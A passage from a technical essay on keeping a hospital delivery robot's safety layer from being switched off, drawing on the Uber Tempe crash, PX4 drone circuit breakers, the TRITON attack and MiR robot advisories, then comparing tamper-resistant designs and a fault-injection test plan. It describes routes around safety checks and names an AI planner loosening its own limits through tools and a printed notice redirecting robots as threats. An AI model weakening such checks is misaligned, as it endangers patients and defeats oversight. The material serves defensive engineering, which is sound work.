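The hospital should therefore keep a full encrypted copy of its robot's log where neither the hospital nor the manufacturer can erase it alone. A hash stored externally can prove that a lost entry existed, but nobody can reconstruct the entry from it. The purchase contract should also state who may read the log after an injury and how quickly the other side must hand it over.

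## How safety functions have been switched off in practice

A log can show afterwards that the hospital robot's speed limit was off when it hit someone. To prevent such a collision, its designers need to know how protections end up switched off. In the documented cases this has happened in five ways, and one incident can involve several of them.

| Route | Documented case | On the hospital robot |
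|---|---|---|
| An explicit off setting | Uber's test car in Tempe; "circuit breakers" on PX4 drones | Someone sets the interceptor to "off" |
| A limit so wide that it never applies | PX4 limits where 0, −1 or infinity means "never" | The speed limit reads 10 m/s |
| A test or maintenance mode left on | Key switches at a petrochemical plant | The robot goes back to the ward in the technician's mode |
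| A path around the layer | Open interfaces on Mobile Industrial Robots' vehicles | A joystick sends speeds straight to the motors |
| Replacement of the software | The same plant's safety controllers | The safety controller runs a program that never brakes |

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had equipped the car with a system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that this system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

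Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for not running both systems at once. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which system to obey if both sent braking commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The real car hit her at 39 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours the factory system. But a British test centre also repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

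Uber's software had its own emergency braking, but when it detected a hazard that needed hard braking, it waited one second before braking to check the hazard and give the human operator a chance to take over. It didn't alert the operator during that second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the one-second delay left only 0.2 seconds to respond. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether. Since it no longer would, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

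That left only the operator to prevent a crash. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show and that she looked up about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. A human supervisor was a weak substitute for automatic brakes because people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it, and Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

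Uber had resolved the technical conflict by the time it resumed testing nine months later. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. It had also removed the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45.

The hospital robot's builder could face the same conflict when adding an interceptor to a wheeled base that already has an obstacle stop. Switching off the older function is the quick solution, but the NTSB criticised Uber for switching off an existing function without replacing everything it could do.

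### Settings that suspend a check

The PX4 drone autopilot has settings called circuit breakers that each suspend a particular check. For example, one lets a drone arm, or enable its motors, while a USB cable is attached, according to a reply in the PX4 forum thread *What does the circuit_breaker mean in commander.cpp*. The user engages a breaker by entering a specific long number, presumably to prevent accidental use. An older copy of PX4's *Parameter Reference* warns that suspending the airspeed sensor check is "at own risk".

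Some protections are off by default. For example, a breaker stops PX4 from ending a flight and releasing a parachute if the drone flips in the air. The same breaker stops PX4 from ending the flight when the drone leaves its permitted area, a response that PX4's safety guide describes as inherently dangerous. This default seems reasonable, since a false alarm would bring down a healthy drone, but an owner who has fitted a parachute may assume it will open if the drone flips.

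Engaging a breaker can also be a routine part of setting up a drone. The hardware maker Drotek sells an autopilot board without the physical safety switch that PX4 checks for. Drotek's *safety switch* guide therefore explains how to suspend that check, with the same "at own risk" warning. Buyers who have to ignore that warning during setup may take the next one less seriously.

### A limit that never applies

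A function can also stay on while its limit is too wide to have any effect. In PX4, a maximum distance of 0 turns off the boundary around the drone's home position, and a maximum flight time of −1 means no maximum. Aeroplane-type drones have an infinite threshold for position error, because that check is meant only for drones that hover. For the delay before an emergency response, however, 0 means "respond immediately", so someone who has learned what 0 does in one setting could easily get another one wrong.

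Suppose a technician means to set the hospital robot's speed limit to 1.0 m/s but leaves out the decimal point, setting it to 10 m/s. The interceptor reports "enabled" and compares every command with the limit, but the robot can't move that fast, so every speed command passes. The log correctly records that the interceptor allowed each speed because it was below the limit.

If the motors can drive the robot at 2 m/s, it now needs 1.4 m to stop instead of 0.45 m. If a patient steps out of a doorway one metre ahead, the robot will hit them at about 1.3 m/s, which is above its intended top speed. The stopping-distance check can't prevent this, because the patient comes into view only when the robot is already too close to stop.

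Other limits can fail the same way. With a heartbeat timeout of one hour, the liveness monitor would not trigger the brakes until an hour after the motion controller crashed. A required clearance of 0 m would let the robot stop with its front edge touching someone. A dashboard that shows only whether each layer is on would look normal in all these cases.

### The key left in "program"

In 2017, attackers altered the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers are separate computers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous, much as the hospital robot's safety controller applies the brakes. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

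Each controller had a key switch with a "program" position for changing the controller's software. The malware could be installed only with the key in that position, according to *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory from ICS-CERT. Experts quoted in Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* said staff had left the key in the "program" position while the plant was running and had left the controller cabinets unlocked. E&E News reports that the attackers compromised at least six controllers.

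A key switch strongly protects a controller against remote attackers, who can't turn it, but only if someone turns it back after each change. The narrator of the podcast Darknet Diaries speculates that staff didn't do this because the controllers were a ten-minute walk from the control room. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) found that a compromised controller executed the attackers' commands whatever the key's position, so turning the key back later wouldn't have removed them.

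Bugs in the attackers' own software caused several controllers to detect a fault and shut the plant down safely. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the attackers wanted the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal, and caused two emergency shutdowns.

After the first shutdown, in June, specialists tested one controller and found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News. The plant restarted, and nobody discovered the attack until the second shutdown in August. An unexplained stop may be the only visible sign that someone has tampered with a safety function, so a hospital that treats every such stop as a nuisance could miss an attack.

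### A default password on the safety controller

Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), a Danish company, makes wheeled transport robots that resemble the hospital robot. According to its *PSA-007* (2021), robots shipped before June 2020 had a default password on their safety controller. Someone with access to the robot's internal network could use this password to alter the controller and disable the emergency stop function.

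The robot would carry on making deliveries, and ordinary use doesn't test a function that acts only in an emergency. According to *CVE-2020-10276*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), navigation would still work, so the loss would be hard to detect before something happened.

Default passwords on the robots' own wireless networks made the first weakness worse. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-002* explains that these passwords could let someone within Wi-Fi range connect. CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, which lists healthcare among the sectors that use these robots, adds that some of the robots' ROS interfaces required no authentication and could let an attacker take control.

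A command sent through those interfaces could bypass any check between the planner and the rest of the software. An intact safety controller should still stop the robot near an obstacle, but an attacker who had also altered the controller could remove that protection. If the main computer or the network could reprogram the hospital robot's safety controller, that controller would likewise be no defence against a takeover like those on the Unitree G1.

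Since June 2020, MiR has supplied each robot with a unique safety-controller password, printed on paper. Owners of older robots have to change the password themselves. The advisories describe a weakness and don't report any injuries.

### Good reasons to suspend a safety function

Apart from the attackers, the people in these cases weren't trying to make a machine dangerous. Hospitals will also sometimes need to suspend a protection, and a robot that didn't allow this would be hard to maintain and occasionally less safe.

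During maintenance, a technician may raise the robot on a stand and spin its wheels to find a noisy bearing. The monitor that compares commanded with measured motion would report a fault because the wheels turn but the robot stays in place.

An engineer testing the safety controller has to disable the interceptor to confirm that the controller stops the robot when the interceptor fails. Brake tests may also require the robot to drive at an obstacle that it would normally slow down for.

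**Freeing a trapped person.** If the robot has pinned a visitor against a wall, its brakes hold 60 kg in place. To protect people, the interceptor may also refuse every command to move while someone is closer than 0.3 m, including a command that would free the visitor. Staff need to be able to free the visitor without first reaching the manufacturer by phone.

Sometimes a check repeatedly stops a machine unnecessarily because its limit is wrong for the hardware. In *Avionics Power High*, a PX4 user couldn't fly because the drone measured its supply at 5.41 volts. The user believed the hardware could take 5.7 volts and asked to raise the limit to 5.5, but had found only a setting that turned the check off. Using that setting would also remove the warning about dangerous voltages.

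### How false stops lead staff to defeat protections

With a heartbeat timeout of 100 ms, the hospital robot would make a false stop about every eight minutes, or about 90 times in twelve hours of driving. If a nurse needs two minutes each time to walk over, look around and press the restart button, the stops take up three hours of nursing time a day, while nobody sees the collisions that the timeout prevents.

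If the motion controller really failed once a year, staff would deal with more than 30,000 false stops for every real one. A nurse who restarts the robot without checking it is almost always right that nothing is wrong, and each uneventful restart makes the next careless one more likely. After a few weeks, someone may ask the technician to make the timeout much longer or switch it off, and from what the ward has seen, this would look like an improvement.

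Engineers respond to false alarms in the same way. Uber chose its one-second delay deliberately, and the NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with a system that would not brake merely to make a crash less severe, in a car whose factory automatic braking was already off.

A looser setting can therefore be safer than the strictest one. The 150 ms timeout chosen for the hospital robot should cause so few false stops that staff have far less reason to disable it.

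## Making a safety layer hard to disable through its settings

If anyone can switch off the hospital robot's safety layer, somebody will do so once it becomes inconvenient. The layer must therefore resist tampering, as a reference monitor must. Five actors could weaken it. A technician may mistype a setting, entering 10 instead of 1.0. The AI planner may raise a limit with its own tools, perhaps only because a nurse asked it to hurry. A remote attacker may take over the main computer, and a person beside the robot may open its case. The manufacturer or the hospital that owns the robot may decide that deliveries take too long and loosen the limits.

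In the table, "blocks" means that the measure prevents the change on its own if engineers build it correctly.

| Measure | Mistaken operator | Planner with tools | Remote attacker on the main computer | Person with physical access | Manufacturer or owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No off setting | Blocks | Blocks, unless it can edit programs | No help | Little help | Forces a new program |
| Fixed bounds that settings can only tighten | Blocks | Blocks, unless it can edit programs | Only on the safety controller | Little help | Forces a new program |
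| Signed settings, old versions refused | Blocks unsigned changes | Blocks if the key is elsewhere | Only if the safety controller checks them | Little help | No help against the key holder |
| Refusal to start without the layer | Catches a missing layer | Catches a missing layer | No help | No help | No help |
| Separate safety controller | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Slows them down | No help |
| Motor power that needs the controller's permission | Blocks driving without it | Blocks | Blocks | Slows them down | No help |
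| Physical key for changes | Blocks if staff remove the key | Blocks | Blocks changes to the controller | No help if they have the key | No help |
| Secure boot and remote attestation, which check the software | Catches wrong software | Catches altered files | Misses attacks on running programs | Slows them down | No help |
| Approval by two people | Adds a second reader | Blocks | Only if the safety controller checks it | Little help | Helps if one works elsewhere |
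| Checksum of the settings on a display | Reveals the change | Reveals the change | Only on the controller's own display | Reveals changed settings | Reveals it to staff |

The protections in the last column are the weakest because the manufacturer writes the programs and holds the keys. Technical measures can expose the manufacturer's changes or force it to involve someone else, but the remaining protection has to come from law, such as EU rules on the corruption of safety functions.

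### Limits that settings can only tighten

If an interceptor has no off setting, its program contains no instruction that skips the check, so neither a technician nor a planner that calls a settings tool can switch the check off. This protection fails if a setting accepts a value extreme enough to have the same effect, such as a speed limit of 10 m/s.

The engineer can close that gap by writing a ceiling of 1.0 m/s into the program when building it. The settings file can then only lower the limit:

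limit in force = min(1.0 m/s, setting)

The hospital could choose 0.6 m/s for a children's ward and later return to 1.0, but no setting would allow 1.1. Speed limits and heartbeat timeouts become stricter as they decrease, while clearances and lists of forbidden zones become stricter as they grow. The engineer has to define the stricter direction for each setting and make sure that 0 is treated as zero rather than as "no limit".

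The formula can also hide a mistake. If a technician wants 0.10 m/s for a test and types 10, the robot drives at 1.0 m/s, ten times the intended speed, without reporting an error. It would be safer to reject any value outside the permitted range, keep the old one and show an error message.

An intruder could still undo the hospital's tightening by raising the speed limit in the children's ward from 0.6 back to 1.0 m/s. Settings can also be too strict. A required clearance of 2 m would trap the robot in almost any corridor, and a very short heartbeat timeout would cause the false stops that lead staff to defeat protections. Each setting therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit.

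Calibration values need the same protection as the limits that depend on them, because changing them can change the effective limit. For example, the robot calculates its speed from how fast its wheels turn and their diameter. If someone enters half the true diameter, the robot can drive at 2.0 m/s while the software calculates 1.0 m/s.

### Signatures, old versions and a second person

A digital signature on the settings file lets the interceptor detect any edit. The signing key has to stay off the robot, or a planner with file access might use it to sign its own changes.

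An old settings file can still carry a valid signature. If last year's version allowed a higher speed during trials, someone could copy it back. The interceptor can prevent this by storing the highest version number it has accepted and refusing anything lower. However, Chepuri and Srivastava warn of a similar weakness in signed missions, where restoring a robot's storage to an earlier snapshot can make an expired authorisation valid again without breaking the signature. They suggest stable storage, counters that only go up, or a trusted remote record.

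A signature also doesn't show that a value is sensible. A technician who types 10 and then signs the file produces a valid file with a dangerous limit. A second person might catch the error before it reaches the robot.

In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, riskier actions need more approvals. Ordinary driving in a public corridor may need approval from one person, while entering a restricted area may need it from both an operator and a supervisor. Disabling a safety interlock needs a set number of approvals from a larger group. The planner can't lower the requirement by describing its action differently, because separate software sorts actions into fixed types. Each approval also applies to only one version and one action, so permission to enter one room doesn't cover other rooms.

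Requiring two approvals offers little protection if one person knows both passwords or the second person approves everything by habit. Two managers at the same hospital may also both want the robot to run faster, so the second approval for any change that loosens a limit should come from outside the hospital, perhaps from the manufacturer's safety team.

Some industrial arms display a checksum, a short code that the software calculates from all the safety settings. Staff record the code when the arm enters service and later check that it hasn't changed. A four-digit hexadecimal code has 65,536 possible values, so an accidental change to the settings will almost certainly produce a different code. But an attacker could make dangerous changes, then adjust unimportant settings until the original code came back. A computer could do this in moments with a four-digit code, but a long cryptographic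 hash would prevent it.

But if the main computer controls the screen, an intruder can display the old code. The safety controller should have its own small display, and a person has to check it.

### Refusing to start and refusing to move

Before a session starts, *PhyAgentOS* (2026), an operating system for AI-driven robots, checks that the skill, the control policy and the target robot are compatible and that the safety configuration permits what the session requests. The hospital robot could likewise refuse to start its motion controller unless the interceptor is running and reports the expected version. This would catch the mistake if a technician forgot to reinstall the interceptor after an update.

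A check at start-up can't detect someone stopping the interceptor ten minutes later. An intruder who controls the computer can also delete the check.

To keep the safety layer in force after start-up, a relay, an electrically operated switch, connects the battery to the motors only while the safety controller sends a pulsing signal. If the pulses stop, the relay opens and springs close the brakes, so unplugging the safety controller stops the robot rather than letting it run unsupervised. The signal should pulse because a stuck output or a short circuit could produce the same voltage as a steady signal.

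Relay contacts can weld together, so engineers usually put two relays in series and test each one. Someone with a screwdriver and a piece of wire can still bridge both. A sealed case would slow that person down and show signs of tampering.

A physical key can restrict changes to the safety controller, unless staff leave it in the "program" position, as they did at the petrochemical plant. The hospital robot could cut motor power whenever its key is in that position, so a technician who forgot to turn the key back would notice when the robot didn't make deliveries. Even then, the key doesn't restrict changes effectively if the manufacturer uses the same one for every robot it sells.

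### Checking the software itself

Secure boot checks the robot's software each time it starts. Feng and colleagues describe the usual chain, which begins with verification code and trusted keys that nobody can change. Each stage then checks the next before handing over control, up to the core of the operating system. The chain has to extend to the interceptor and its settings to protect them.

*CyFence* (Longari et al., 2025) points out that secure boot does not stop an attacker who exploits a memory flaw while a program is running. Such an attacker can change the interceptor's copy in memory and leave the file intact, so the robot passes its next start-up check and the attacker can break in again.

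With remote attestation, the robot proves to another computer which software it loaded. The hospital's server sends a fresh random number, and protected hardware on the robot signs that number together with hashes of the loaded programs and sends everything back. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an earlier reply. If the interceptor's hash isn't on the server's list of known hashes, the server can withhold new deliveries.

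Like secure boot, ordinary attestation describes programs only as the robot loaded them. Control-flow attestation also records the path a program takes while it runs, but this can conflict with real-time operation, a problem that *ISC-FLAT* (2023) addresses. Neither kind can brake the robot when the server is out of reach, so attestation is better for deciding whether a robot should start work than for stopping one that is already moving.

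### From 1.0 to 10 m/s under three designs

Consider what happens when someone tries to change the hospital robot's limit from 1.0 to 10 m/s.

**A plain settings file.** The technician enters 10 as the speed limit, saves the file and restarts the robot. The interceptor loads the new limit and approves every speed the motors can reach, up to 2 m/s. Because nothing protects the file, a remote attacker could make the same edit, and so could the planner if it has a tool for writing files.

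With **a signed settings file on the main computer**, the same edit invalidates the signature, so the interceptor rejects the file and the robot stays parked until someone restores a valid one. This protects against the technician's slip and against a planner that can write files but not sign them.

A remote attacker with full control can get around the signature without forging it, by replacing the public key that the interceptor uses, removing the comparison from the interceptor's program or sending speeds straight to the motors. The hospital might see a valid file with the limit still set to 1.0 m/s while the robot drives at 2 m/s.

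**A separate controller with a fixed ceiling.** A separate safety controller stores the 1.0 m/s ceiling in a program that the main computer can't change. The only settings message the main computer can send it is a request for a lower limit. If the main computer requests 10 m/s, the controller refuses the request, keeps the old limit and records the attempt.

The attacker may then ignore the settings and order the wheels to accelerate. The controller reads its own wheel sensors and applies the brakes when the speed passes 1.0 m/s. With speed checks every 20 ms, a 50 ms delay before the brakes act and motors that accelerate the robot at 1 m/s², the speed peaks at 1.07 m/s. The robot stops within 0.36 m of passing the limit, less than the 0.45 m that its designers already allow for.

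This design still depends on the sensors, the wiring and the manufacturer. Someone who opened the case could swap the controller, and the manufacturer could release a version with a ceiling of 10. But an error or intrusion on the main computer can no longer raise the top speed, and that protection seems worth the cost of a small extra computer.

### Keeping control after an intrusion

Many methods for keeping a safety function working beside a compromised program build on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple safety controller can take over from a complex one. The original design protects against faults in the complex controller, but *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module both run correctly. If all three run on one computer, an intruder can stop them all.

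*S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the safety controller and the decision module on a separate programmable chip. The complex controller ran fifty times a second on a desktop processor under Linux to keep a rod balanced upright. The chip checked the rod's position and timed each of the complex controller's calculations, which normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds. When the researchers inserted extra instructions, the chip detected the delay within 5.7 microseconds. Detecting the change by monitoring only the rod would have taken about 10 milliseconds.

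The extra instructions were a harmless loop, so the test shows that the chip detects unusual timing but doesn't show that it would detect a careful attacker. The method might suit the hospital robot's motion controller, which repeats a short calculation every 20 ms, but it wouldn't suit a planner whose response time varies by seconds. *S3A* also assumes that nobody updates the system remotely, which isn't true of a robot that receives firmware updates over the network.

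A second chip adds cost, weight and power use. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, kept both parts on one chip by using a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. On a wheeled rover, one virtual machine controlled the distance sensor and motors and had no internet access. The other was online and ran the neural network that steered the rover.

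To imitate an attack, the team sent the online machine a message that raised the network's maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover still reached the end of its 20 m corridor because the protected machine reduced the speed whenever the walls were too close. In a separate run, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the protected machine triggered a stop within one 100 ms sensor cycle.

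The team acknowledges that the message may not count as a proper cyberattack, and the trial didn't test whether an intruder could break out of the online machine. Away from obstacles, the protected machine also passed on the doubled speed unchanged. The hospital robot would need an absolute maximum speed as well as limits that depend on distance.

Other designs rely on TrustZone, a feature of many ARM processors that divides the chip into a secure part and a normal part. The hardware prevents programs in the normal part from reading or changing secure memory. Longari and colleagues used the secure part to check a controller's output and left the controller itself outside. Moving the whole controller inside would have made the trusted code larger and harder to verify, and every update would have given attackers another way in.

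On a small development board, the check added 27 microseconds to each control cycle with a precomputed table and 502 without one. Its effect on braking was tested only in a simulation of a car's anti-lock brakes. Without the check, the worst tampering lengthened the braking distance from 62.9 to 90.7 m. With it, a backup controller took over after 0.18 s and the car stopped in 63.9 m. Subtler tampering took up to 0.88 s to detect but barely affected the braking.

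*Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) protected the program that plans a drone's path by running it in TrustZone on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small hobby computer, next to an ordinary Linux system. The program could use Linux for networking and storage but didn't have to wait for a reply. It also had sole control of the distance sensor and the link to the autopilot. Otherwise, any program on the computer could crash the drone by ordering the autopilot to switch off its motors.

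In the test, an obstacle appeared in the flight path after take-off. When the researchers killed a planner running as an ordinary program, the drone failed to avoid the obstacle. With the protected planner, they couldn't cause a failure even by crashing Linux completely. The trusted operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux, though 28,000 is still a lot to verify.

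These results don't cover an attacker who can open the robot. Habeeb and Chen exclude physical attacks, and *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes hardware threats as outside TrustZone's protection. Habeeb and Chen also observe that deployed machines seem to use such protected areas largely for secure boot and cryptography, so a buyer who sees "TrustZone" on a specification sheet should ask whether the code enforcing the speed limit runs inside it.

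### Restarting before an intruder can do harm

Another way to limit an intruder is to restart the computer before they have time to cause an accident. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, used this cycle:

1. The computer restarts from read-only storage with its network and other outside connections off.
2. A simple controller steadies the machine while software calculates how long an attacker with full control would need to make an accident unavoidable.
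3. The computer sends a restart time within that period to a separate timer chip, which accepts only one value per cycle.
4. The computer turns its connections back on and works normally until the timer forces the next restart.

The team tested this on a bench-mounted model helicopter, whose computer took 390 ms to restart. In one attack, malicious code turned off the rotors as soon as the connections came back. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but made no progress because it spent nearly all its time restarting and recovering.

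The longest safe interval between restarts was 1.23 s for the helicopter and 6,235 s for a simulated warehouse heating system, because a helicopter falls quickly and a building takes a long time to overheat. Even without an attack, the helicopter's main controller would be available only 64.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the heating system's.

The hospital robot's situation is more like the helicopter's. Suppose a patient is standing 3 m ahead and an attacker could drive the robot at 2 m/s. After the restart, the robot needs 1.4 m to stop and 0.3 m of clearance, so it can travel only 1.3 m before the restart finishes, which takes 0.65 s. If restarting takes 390 ms, the robot would have 0.26 s to work before the next restart. A computer that takes 40 s to restart could not provide this protection.

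Restarting at the charger may still be worthwhile. A 40 s restart every half hour would take up about 2% of the robot's time and remove malicious code that exists only in memory. It wouldn't repair the flaw that let the attacker in, as Abdi and colleagues acknowledge, or undo changes to writable files. The separate safety controller would still have to prevent collisions.

The times from these studies measure different things, so they don't show which design is fastest:

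| Study | Platform | What the time measures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S3A* | Desktop processor and separate chip | Detecting extra instructions | 5.7 µs |
| Nesti and colleagues | Rover with two virtual machines | Message between the machines and back | 10 µs or less in over 99% of cases |
| Longari and colleagues | Microcontroller with TrustZone | Check added to each control cycle | 27 or 502 µs |
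| Habeeb and Chen | Raspberry Pi 4B | Average time to open a file, protected and ordinary | 16.8 and 14.3 µs |
| Abdi and colleagues | Development board for a model helicopter | Complete restart | 390 ms |

Except for the restart, the delays are small compared with the hospital robot's 20 ms control cycle, so speed is no reason to leave its safety function unprotected on the main computer.

### Robot safety computers on the market

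Commercial products now combine a fast AI computer with a separate safety processor. NVIDIA sells one called IGX Thor as part of its Halos safety system for robots. NVIDIA says the "safety island" in IGX Thor has its own power, clocks and connections and is physically isolated from the main processors. Agility is building IGX Thor into the system that its humanoid robot Digit uses to detect people.

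NVIDIA describes the safety island as capable of SIL 3, the second highest of four levels in the functional safety standard IEC 61508. This claim applies only to the component, and a robot maker still has to get the finished robot certified by an outside body. NVIDIA's announcement includes no measured stopping times and no results from attacks on the main processors, so a buyer should ask for both.

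The same announcement describes a way to suspend a robot's protection. An autonomous forklift may crawl or stop inside a trailer because its sensors register the walls as obstacles. In NVIDIA's example, fixed cameras watch the loading area. When the forklift is in the trailer and the area is clear of people, software on the safety island mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. The onboard system comes back on if a worker enters the area or a camera is blocked.

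TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, inspected the safety concept, but the announcement gives no accident or error rates. Because the cameras are part of the forklift's protection, an attacker who could feed them false images might switch that protection off. On the hospital robot, corridor cameras should only be able to tighten limits, for example by slowing the robot before a blind corner.

### When the rules are wrong

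A layer that nobody can change will keep enforcing a bad rule. The hospital can correct some errors by tightening a setting. If wet floors halve the robot's braking to 1 m/s², lowering the speed limit to 0.76 m/s keeps the stopping distance within 0.45 m. But if a new ward has doorways 1.05 m wide, the robot can't enter unless the rule requiring 1.1 m is loosened.

The objection rules out a layer that is fixed forever. Kim and colleagues want guardrails that engineers can update but that no action can bypass while the robot runs. A layer can meet both requirements if changes to its fixed bounds go through a separate process that involves neither the planner nor the settings file. The manufacturer can build and test a new version, two organisations can sign it, and a technician can install it with the robot parked and the key turned.

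However, an update can introduce new faults. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a staged process for updating robot skills. Software first checks that the new version fits the existing interfaces, safety policies, expected behaviour and recovery plans. The new version then runs in an isolated test environment, and after that alongside the old version without controlling the robot (shadow deployment). If it passes, it takes over under monitoring, and the system can return to the old version.

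The team ran six rounds of updates on a simulated robot arm, repeating the experiment with 15 random starting points. Installing each update immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. The staged process had no unsafe activations and a success rate of 67.4%. Shadow deployment also revealed 40% of the faults that the isolated tests had missed.

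Rolling back to the old version succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation. These were simulated updates to skills, not to a safety layer, but they suggest that a hospital should practise rolling back before it needs to.

Returning to the last good version also conflicts with the rule against restoring old settings. If the safety controller rejects every lower version number, it will reject the last good version along with the dangerous ones. The manufacturer can solve this by signing the old rules again under a new number. For example, if version 8 is faulty, the manufacturer can reissue the contents of version 7 as version 9.

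A new version takes days or weeks, which is too long for a technician looking for a noisy bearing. A maintenance mode can suspend one named check for a short time while tightening other limits. For the bearing test, the safety controller could ignore the mismatch between wheel speed and movement for 15 minutes. The robot would refuse deliveries, and the wheels would turn only while the technician held down a button.

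The controller could also cap the speed at 0.1 m/s. If the robot slipped off its stand, it would stop in about 2 cm, and any impact would have a hundredth of the energy of one at full speed. Some brake tests need full speed, so they belong in a fenced area away from patients.

The safety controller should time the 15 minutes on its own clock, and the mode should end early if someone removes the key or restarts the robot. The log should record who started the mode, which check it suspended and when it ended. The robot should also send the latest hash outside the hospital when the mode starts and when it ends.

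Staff could still use the mode as an off switch by renewing it all day. The controller could require a second person's approval after two renewals. Frequent renewals may also mean the rule is wrong, in which case the hospital should ask for a new version. To free a trapped person, staff should use the manual brake release, which needs no key or approval.

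## Testing the assembled layers and meeting the legal requirements

The hospital robot can fail even if every layer passes its own tests. For example, the interceptor may miss its 20 ms deadline only when the computer is also writing a large camera file. Engineers therefore have to test the layers together, and they should decide what counts as a failure before they see any results.

### A test plan for the hospital robot

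Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. Testers can use the robot's threat list to decide where to inject faults, and they can try attacks at the same places.

| Entry point | What the tester injects | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery orders | An order with a bad signature; a copy of yesterday's valid order | The robot rejects both and logs them |
| Text in the scene | A printed notice telling robots to leave trays in the corridor | The destination doesn't change |
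| Distance sensor | A frozen reading; a reading that grows steadily too long; an unplugged cable | The robot stops at least 0.3 m from the obstacle |
| Planner | A plan that crosses the operating area | The interceptor rejects it before the robot sets off |
| Motion commands | 1.4 m/s; "not a number"; no command at all | The wheels stay within 1.0 m/s, and the robot brakes when commands stop |
| Motion controller | A crash at a random moment | The brakes act within 0.2 s |
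| Settings | A speed limit of 10 m/s; an old signed file | The limit stays at 1.0 m/s |
| Log | A changed entry; a missing final hour | Comparison with the hashes held outside reveals both |

The team can run most of these tests in simulation first, then with the wheels off the ground, and finally in a fenced area with a padded dummy in place of a patient. Simulation allows thousands of variations, but it includes only the conditions someone thought to add, such as a wet floor.

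The most important count is missed hazards, meaning injected faults or attacks after which the robot broke a limit. Stopping 0.2 m from the dummy is a miss because the robot must keep 0.3 m clear, even though it would have hurt nobody. The team also has to count false stops during ordinary deliveries and measure the share of deliveries the robot completes within its limits.

The longest delay matters more than the average, and a careless test can miss it. The brakes take 200 ms to act in the worst case, but only 150 ms if the motion controller crashes just before its next heartbeat is due. A script that always triggers the crash at that point would record 150 ms every time. With 30 crashes at random moments, there is about a 95% chance that at least one produces a delay within 5 ms of the worst case.

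After the stop, testers should also check that the robot stays still when the heartbeat returns, and that it finishes the delivery or hands it over once a nurse has restarted it. The team records how often this works and how long it takes.

The team then repeats the tests with one layer removed at a time. With the interceptor off, a command for 1.4 m/s should still make the safety controller brake. With the safety controller unplugged, the motors should have no power. If removing a layer doesn't change the results, either another layer covers the same hazards or the tests never exercised the missing one. The test software needs its own version number, and the hospital's server should refuse to send deliveries to any robot that runs it.

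### One thousand simulated trials

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) carried out much of this kind of plan in simulation. Their robot is an arm on a wheeled base that acts only by calling one of six registered skills, such as grasping an object. Before each action, an admission check confirms that the robot may use the skill in its current setting, and a policy guard checks details of the request such as speed and location. A watcher monitors the action while it runs. A recovery manager selects the response to a failure, and a human override holds risky requests until someone approves them.

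The team ran 1,000 trials in five batches of 200. About half contained an unauthorised action, and the rest were meant to test six kinds of violation during an action, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The table compares the full system with three simpler ones. "Unsafe continuation" means an action carried on after a violation.

| Measure | No checks | Fixed rules before the action | Checks inside each skill | Full system |
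|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions intercepted | 0% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 96.2% |
| Runtime violations detected | 0% | 0% | 35.1% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe continuation | 100% | 100% | 64.9% | 22.2% |
| Successful recovery | 33.4% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 91.4% |
| Average recovery time | 1.28 s | 0.90 s | 0.60 s | 0.17 s |

The full system let through 19 of 499 unauthorised actions and blocked none of the 501 authorised ones. The lack of false rejections is weak evidence of how the system would perform in real use, because the simulation clearly separated permitted actions from forbidden ones. Qin and colleagues expect false rejections in real use. They also concede that the three simpler systems are easy to beat, and they did not directly compare their system with a guard such as RoboGuard.

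The next table gives the results with each component removed, from a separate set of runs.

| Component removed | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
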